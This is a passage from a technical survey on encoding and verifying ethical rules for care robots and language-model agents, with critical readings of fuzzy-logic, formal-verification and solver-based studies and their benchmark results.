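Suppose she is wearing a T-shirt and a hat when she asks the robot to open the curtains. The total is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so she counts as undressed, and the robot has to estimate her distress. It uses her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each combination of these, such as "old, with high blood pressure, heart rate and temperature", indicates low, medium or high distress, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A combination applies only as strongly as its weakest condition. If one that indicates medium distress applies to degree 0.55 and one that indicates high distress applies to degree 0.45, the score is the weighted average:

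(0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8) / (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.635

The cut-off for high distress is 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains. With a score of 0.59, it would leave them closed.

Assadi and Inverardi use the same score, 0.635, but omit the calculation. They justify the cut-off by saying that high distress dominates above 0.6. But by their formula, medium and high distress balance at 0.65 when low distress contributes nothing. The user in the example therefore counts as highly distressed even though the evidence for medium distress is stronger.

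The values for clothing improve on a single label because people differ about whether a robe is enough, and each user can set her own. The distress score is harder to defend because its four inputs, with three levels each, give 81 combinations, and somebody has to decide what each one indicates. A racing heart may also come from climbing the stairs rather than from distress. Assadi and Inverardi did not test the method with users.

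The robot must either open the curtains or leave them closed, so even a graded rule needs a cut-off. A reasonable compromise is to calculate a measure such as `undressed` by degrees and keep the SLEEC rule itself strict. FDR and LEGOS-SLEEC could then still check the rule, and the user could change her clothing values without rewriting the rule.

### Checking a graded decision about medicine

Another way to check graded rules is to compare them with what experts expect. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) does this for a robot whose patient refuses his medicine, the kind of case MedEthEx was built for. The robot's rules estimate the risk to the patient from the severity of his illness and his mental condition. The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high.

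Dyoub and Lisi separate verification, which looks for errors in the structure of the rules, from validation, which compares the model with a reference that experts approve. They split the rules into 12 simple ones and draw them as a fuzzy Petri net, a graph that links conditions to conclusions and carries degrees of truth along the links. They find no missing links, contradictions, loops or duplicates.

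During validation, Dyoub and Lisi also found that the model left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which the reference included. They added these consequences and then tested two cases. Each rule has a certainty factor, and the truth value of its conclusion is that factor multiplied by the truth value of its least true condition.

- The illness is severe to degree 0.9, and the patient's mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. The rule has a factor of 0.9, so the risk is high to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The reference requires more than 0.70, so the model passes.
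- The illness is of medium severity to degree 0.9, his mental condition is good to degree 0.8, and the long-term consequences are medium to degree 0.8. The risk is low to degree 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi give the same value for trying again later, which is below the required 0.70, so the model fails.

By their own formula, the researchers should also have multiplied the second result by 0.8, the factor of the rule that chooses the action, which gives 0.512. Even if every input were certain, the result would be only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. No patient of this kind could pass the test, so either the certainty factors or the required value must be wrong. Validation can expose such a fault, but it can't show which of the two is wrong. The researchers had implemented only the part that estimates risk.

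The model also handles refusals differently from MedEthEx. If a patient in good mental condition refuses treatment for a severe illness, the model's robot tries again later, whereas MedEthEx accepted a fully autonomous refusal of even a life-saving antibiotic. Both sets of rules can pass a check for contradictions, so that check cannot show which one treats the patient properly.

### Does the agent obey its rules?

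A consistent code is no use if the agent ignores it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, proved that an agent follows its ethical policy when it chooses between plans. An earlier version in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* controlled an unmanned aircraft. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the method, under the name ETHAN:

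1. In normal operation, the agent relies on behaviour that its designers have already tested or verified.
2. In an exceptional situation, a planning program proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it affects.
3. An ethical policy for that context ranks the plans by the principles they violate.
4. The agent chooses the plan that ranks highest.

The researchers then used model checking to prove that the agent violates a principle only if every other available plan is worse. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that a model checker for programs analyses the actual program instead of a separate model of it, and examines every way the program can run.

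The proof covers the agent's choice of plan but not the information behind it. Dennis and colleagues claim only that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the aircraft wrongly believes that a field is empty, or if the planner never proposes a safer place to land, the agent can make a terrible choice that is still consistent with the theorem.

Calinescu and colleagues give an example in which the rule is sound but the robot's design violates it. Engineers have the robot, ALMI, finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The verification tool prints a sequence in which the user falls while ALMI is fetching ingredients, and ALMI calls for help after five minutes, though the rule allows only four. The tool checks a model of the robot's software, so it would not reveal a camera's failure to detect the fall.

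Turning a rule into software can also introduce errors. Calinescu and colleagues changed the fall rule to protect unresponsive users, but then described a runtime check that blocks the call unless the user agrees or something more urgent happens, such as a smoke alarm. An unconscious user can't agree, so this check would bring back the fault they had fixed.

### Are the rules right?

An agent can also provably obey a rule that many people would reject. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) translates ranked moral rules into conditions that a theorem prover can check. In its example, agent C can't make a meeting on the date that agent A proposed. C must tell A and B why, but a higher-ranked rule forbids hurting them. Of the four possible answers, the true one would hurt A but not B, so C must tell B the truth and give A one of two others. Unless one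 of those two is a refusal to explain, C has to lie to A, and a prover would confirm that it had behaved correctly.

Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) report a harder case in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*. A patient wears sensors that monitor her vital signs, and she can switch from full to partial monitoring. The researchers found a situational conflict between two rules using LEGOS-SLEEC. One rule stops outdoor monitoring when her new consent settings take effect. The other requires that once outdoor monitoring has started, the system must be carrying it out within 300 seconds. If she withdraws consent while the task is running, the system can't satisfy both rules and gets stuck.

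Two specialists in software requirements and the system's engineer met to resolve the conflict. The engineer said turning off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. They agreed to anonymize the data and change how the system transmits it. They also removed the rule that restricted outdoor monitoring after a change of consent.

The revised policy removes the conflict by dropping what the patient asked for. Anonymous data protects her from some misuse, and keeping it from the central hub would protect her more, but the sensors keep recording after she says no. The group could instead have kept her rule and made an exception to the monitoring rule. That might have been dangerous for a patient who depends on an alarm. She might have accepted the compromise if someone had explained this danger to her, but no patient took part in the meeting.

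Calinescu and colleagues say that developers should cancel a project if they can't find rules that people agree on and that the technology can satisfy. By that standard, a monitor whose sensors must keep running after the patient withdraws consent may not be ready for use, even if its rules are consistent and its software obeys them.

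## Language models that read the situation and logic that applies the rule

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that machines could not work directly with natural language and would not do so in the foreseeable future. Nobody could simply give a robot Asimov's laws and tell it to obey them, so people had to translate every rule and fact into logic first. Language models have removed this limit. A model can read a hospital's privacy policy and a caller's message, and write a plausible reply within seconds. Designers now have to choose how much of the decision to leave to the model, and there are three main arrangements:

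| Arrangement | Form of the rules | Source of the facts | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | ordinary English | the model | the model |
| Full translation | logic, written by the model | the model | a solver |
| Fixed rules | logic, written by people | the model | a solver |

In the earlier disclosure experiments, the models' privacy rules were in the prompt, and banning certain disclosures reduced them but did not eliminate them. In the other two arrangements, the model does not make the final decision.

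### One request, from message to verdict

Suppose the scheduling agent's policy says, in English, to give the patient's diagnosis to anyone who is treating her, and to others only if she has agreed. Under full translation, the model turns this into ASP, where `asks(P)` means that person P wants the diagnosis:

```
tell(P)     :- asks(P), treats(P).
tell(P)     :- asks(P), agreed(P).
withhold(P) :- asks(P), not tell(P).
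```

A request then goes through these steps:

1. A message arrives: "This is Nora, the nurse at Dr Patel's clinic. I'm preparing for Tuesday at ten. What diagnosis is on the referral?"
2. The model extracts two facts, `asks(nora)` and `treats(nora)`.
3. The solver matches them with the top rule and derives `tell(nora)`, which blocks the bottom rule.
4. The only answer set contains `tell(nora)`, so the agent sends the diagnosis.
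5. A template turns the derivation into an explanation: Nora may have the diagnosis because she asked for it and is treating the patient.

Suppose instead that Nora is the nurse at the crane company where the patient works. She is preparing for the patient's return on Wednesday and is not treating her. If the model infers from the word "nurse" that Nora is treating the patient, it extracts the same two facts. The solver then derives the same verdict, and the agent gives the same explanation, word for word. The employer now has the diagnosis, and an auditor who read only the derivation would find no error, because every step after the extraction is valid.

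The model can also mistranslate the policy. In February 2025, Beiser and Penz found that GPT-4o-mini had trouble with negation when it wrote ASP. In one case it wrote `-not`, which mixes classical negation with negation as failure. A solver rejects such a line, so the designers find the mistake. A mistake in valid ASP is more dangerous because the program still runs. If the model translates "only if she has agreed" as `tell(P) :- asks(P), not refused(P)`, the program gives the diagnosis to anyone who asks unless the patient has refused them.

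A model that read messages more accurately would avoid some of these errors, but a message shows only what its sender claims. In a safer design, the model would extract `claims_to_treat(nora)` from the message, and the system would take `treats` from the clinic's records. The model would then supply only the facts that have to come from the message.

### Rules about tax, baggage and housing

Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DEONTICBENCH*, compared direct answers with full translation on 6,232 tasks about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. In one kind of tax task, the model reads several thousand words of statute and a short description of a person's circumstances, then calculates what that person owes. For full translation, the model writes the rules and facts in Prolog, a logic programming language older than ASP. Some prompts include worked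 examples of such programs.

These are results from April 2026 on the hardest cases, with between 28 and 80 cases of each kind:

| Task | GPT-5.1, direct | GPT-5.1, Prolog | GPT-5.1, Prolog with examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Prolog | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Baggage fee | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
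| Is a claim about tax correct? | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Does the immigration appeal succeed? | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 7.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Housing question, yes or no | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

The two rows about amounts give the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1 scores, averaged over the two possible answers. The F1 score for "yes" combines how often the model's "yes" is right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Guessing would score around 50. Claude's 7.2 on immigration is so far below this that the scoring program probably couldn't read many of its answers and counted them as wrong.

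Prolog with examples did much better than direct answers on baggage fees, where OpenAI's o3 scored 90.8% using Prolog and 37.8% answering directly. But both models in the table judged claims about tax better without Prolog. The samples are small, and most scores have a margin of error of 10 to 19 points.

The choice of hard cases also affects the comparison. Dou and colleagues first collected cases in which o3, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed at least once when using Prolog, and people then removed the unclear ones. This selection counts against Prolog, so the results understate its lead on baggage and housing and overstate the lead of direct answers on tax claims. It may also explain why GPT-5.1 usually beat the newer GPT-5.2 when both wrote Prolog, since GPT-5.2's own failures helped select the cases. Dou and colleagues conclude instead that stronger general reasoning does not carry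 over to these tasks.

Most wrong answers came from programs that ran but gave the wrong result, as in the company nurse example. Dou and colleagues examined the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In more than 93% of the housing cases, the model had applied the wrong rule. For tax amounts, the most common error was recording the wrong facts, such as someone's filing status. For baggage fees, it was a mistake in arithmetic or in applying a threshold. A solver can prevent only errors in inference and calculation, and only if the program specifies the right calculation.

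### Translating the policy once

If a model translates the rules again for every request, each translation can introduce new errors. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, have Claude Opus 4.7 translate a policy into ASP once. A smaller model then extracts the facts of each request, given a list of facts to look for but not the policy. This is close to the arrangement with fixed rules, and people could check the program before anyone used it.

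Their tests from August 2026 cover airline fees, income tax, the salary rules for basketball transfers, and a company's rules of conduct at work. The table compares this method with putting the whole policy in the prompt, using whichever of two prompts did better:

| Model and method | Airline | Tax | Basketball | Conduct at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, policy in the prompt | 38% | 10% | 25% | 95% |
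| GPT-OSS-120B, facts only, with solver | 100% | 31% | 48% | 96% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, policy in the prompt | 1% | 0% | 32% | 96% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, facts only, with solver | 61% | 31% | 36% | 93% |

Nair and colleagues also reworded each request in six ways, for example by adding distractions or making the writer sound frustrated. GPT-OSS's accuracy on airline fees fell from 100% to 98% with the solver, and from 38% to 27% with the policy in the prompt.

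All four models that Nair and colleagues tested scored exactly 31% on tax with the solver, although one is about fifteen times the size of another. The limit is therefore probably in the translated policy, which all four shared. The paper reports known gaps in some of the translations. A fixed program with a gap gives the same wrong answer every time, even if a better model extracts the facts.

The comparison favors the solver in two ways. First, Opus 4.7 wrote the program, but the main results do not include Opus 4.7's own answers with the policy in the prompt, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger model. Second, Nair and colleagues give 40% as the best result for full translation on airline fees, but this was GPT-5.1's score without worked examples on Dou and colleagues' hard cases. On the same cases, o3 with examples reached 90.8%.

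The method also uses fewer tokens (words or parts of words) than the prompt when the policy is long. An airline request took about 1,200 tokens instead of 11,700. For tax, the number fell from about 9,800 to 4,100. For the short rules of conduct, the method used nearly twice as many tokens as the prompt.

In the airline test, 94 of the 300 requests had more than one answer set, because the policy did not settle which bag travels free. The researchers added an instruction to choose the cheapest result for the passenger, which is a reasonable reading, but the airline might not agree. If an ethical code had the same kind of gap, someone with more authority than a programmer would need to fill it.

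The solver made almost no difference on the rules of conduct, which come closest to ethical rules. One of these rules forbids working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. Once the model classifies a message as describing this, the solver has nothing left to infer. The same would happen with a rule that uses an open-textured term such as "harmful".

### How the choice of language affects accuracy

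Renaming `treats(nora)` to `p1(nora)` makes no difference to a solver, but it affects how a language model handles the code. Beiser and Penz had GPT-4o-mini translate logic puzzles about invented creatures into ASP. It solved 42.4% of them when the worked example used names such as `p1` and `p2`, and 95.6% with meaningful names, comments and clearly marked code. Designers should therefore choose names that describe the facts, even if no person will read them.

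*Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) compared four formal languages using seven models and similar puzzles. Two notations for first-order logic did best, averaging 65.3% and 60.4%. ASP averaged 53.9%, and Pyke, a rule language for Python programs, averaged 45.8%. The order changed from model to model. ASP had the highest average with DeepSeek-R1, at 88.8%, but averaged only 6.8% with a small Llama model. The puzzles don't have the kinds of defaults and exceptions an ethical code needs, so these averages are a weak reason to give up ASP for such a code.

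### Results on ethical reasoning

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) tests how the choice of logic affects ethical arguments. Its 103 cases include 47 with patterns typical of bioethics, such as a conflict between two duties. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation meant to connect them. A model translates all three into logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model uses the point where the proof failed to revise the explanation, up to three times.

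In one case, a patient who is severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that you should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that you ought to treat him. The explanation given is that his refusal would normally be a reason not to treat him, but his confusion undercuts it, leaving only the reason to treat him.

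The prover could not derive the conclusion from this because no premise connected having a reason to do something with having a duty to do it. To repair the argument in standard deontic logic, GPT-4o added a premise that you ought to give the treatment when the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against is undercut. In first-order logic, it only added an exception for patients who lack mental competence, which still doesn't lead to a duty.

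The best result in January 2026 was 77.67% (80 of the 103 cases), from GPT-4o with standard deontic logic. First-order logic did better on common-sense cases and worse on ethical ones. Two logics with conditional obligations, which can represent contrary-to-duty cases such as Chisholm's, led to more syntax errors. A logic that suits ethics better can therefore still do worse if models make more errors when writing it.

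However, the score measures how often the models found an explanation that made a conclusion supplied by Farjami and colleagues provable, not how often they reached the right ethical judgment. To complete a proof, the models sometimes added a substantial ethical principle. In one of the conditional logics, GPT-4o wrote that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. Many doctors would accept this, but the model added it because the proof needed it. Given the opposite conclusion, it might have found a principle for that instead. The method is therefore useful for exposing a missing premise, as long as people decide whether to accept the one the model proposes.

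### Inferring a user's wishes from her earlier decisions

A user's own choices can also serve as premises. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, describe a system called ARIEL, which predicts whether a user would share a piece of information. It represents each request by the five parameters of contextual integrity and works as follows:

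1. A model ranks the possible values of each parameter except the data subject, for example from the least to the most sensitive data and from the most to the least trusted recipient.
2. For a new request, the program finds earlier ones that differ from it in one parameter at most.
3. The model places the two differing values on the ranking.
4. An earlier approval carries over if the new request ranks no higher. An earlier refusal carries over if it ranks no lower.
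5. If several earlier decisions apply, the majority wins. If there is a tie or none applies, the agent asks the user.

Someone who let a bank have her full social security number to open an account would presumably let it have part of the number for the same purpose. Similarly, if the patient refused to tell her employer that she had a medical appointment, the agent should not tell the employer her diagnosis.

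But a single ranking doesn't suit every recipient. The patient might tell her sister the diagnosis but hide the appointment time, because her sister would insist on coming. ARIEL would probably rank the time as less sensitive than the diagnosis and share it. Flemings and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave recipient-specific rankings for later work.

They tested the system on answers from two earlier surveys, about smart-home assistants and about student data. It had 60 of each person's decisions and had to predict 10 more. These are GPT-5's results on student data from December 2025:

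| Method | Requests decided | F1, approvals | F1, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier decisions in the prompt, model may abstain | 2,961 of 3,020 | 74.4 | 83.2 |
| ARIEL | 1,603 of 3,020 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| Earlier decisions in the prompt, only the requests ARIEL decided | 1,603 | 82.0 | 88.6 |

Flemings and colleagues report that ARIEL raises the score on approvals from 74.4 to 84.8 out of 100, which reduces the error by 40.6%. But ARIEL left nearly half of the requests to the user, and the scores exclude those. On the requests it did decide, an ordinary prompt scored only 2.8 points lower on approvals and 0.6 lower on refusals, so most of the gain comes from recognising which requests to pass on. That is valuable in an agent that can't take back a disclosure, although a user who has to answer about half of the requests may stop reading them carefully.

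Of 20 errors that Flemings and colleagues examined, 10 came from a wrong ranking and 5 from misplacing a value on the ranking. In the other 5, the person's decisions contradicted each other. One person refused to share bank details for making payments but agreed to share them for no stated purpose. Logic can expose such a contradiction but can't show which of the two answers the person meant.

The test also assumes that every request is genuine, so it would not catch a company nurse posing as a clinic nurse. It measures whether the system predicts people's preferences, not whether sharing the information is right.

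### What a solver adds to a strong model

Supporters claim that solvers make verdicts repeatable, let people inspect the reasons, and make rules easy to amend. Verdicts are repeatable only if the rules and facts stay the same. A model that writes a new program for each case may write a different one when it runs the same case again. In Nair and colleagues' system, the program is fixed, so only the extracted facts can vary.

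The reasons in a derivation are easier to inspect than a model's own account, which may not describe how the model reached its answer. Asking a model for reasons can also make its answer worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro became less accurate when Flemings and colleagues had it explain itself before judging from a user's earlier decisions. A derivation identifies the rule and facts behind a verdict but doesn't show why the model recorded `treats(nora)`, so the agent should store the sentence that each fact came from.

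Amending a rule can take only a small edit. If the patient decides that nobody may receive her diagnosis by email, the designers can add `not by_email(P)` to both rules for telling. But the model also has to start extracting whether each request came by email. If nobody adds this to its list of facts, `not by_email(P)` will always hold, so the new condition will have no effect. None of these studies measured how often people make such mistakes.

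Some people expect stronger models to make solvers unnecessary, and results on puzzles support them. In Beiser and colleagues' tests from September 2025, the small Llama model solved at most 68.8% of a set of puzzles with step-by-step prompting and 93.2% with a solver. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 99.8% and 100%.

On some tasks involving legal and company rules, strong models still did much better with a solver, as o3's results on baggage fees show. More reasoning effort did not steadily improve accuracy in calculating tax. But the strongest models in that comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better at answering directly. They would probably also extract facts and write programs better, which would improve the results with a solver too.

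There is hardly any evidence on this question for ethical rules. Farjami and colleagues compared different logics but did not test a model that judged the cases directly. Even if such a model were as accurate as a solver, a hospital could only check a sample of its answers before using it. With fixed rules, the hospital could also use a tool such as LEGOS-SLEEC to search the whole set of rules for conflicts beforehand.
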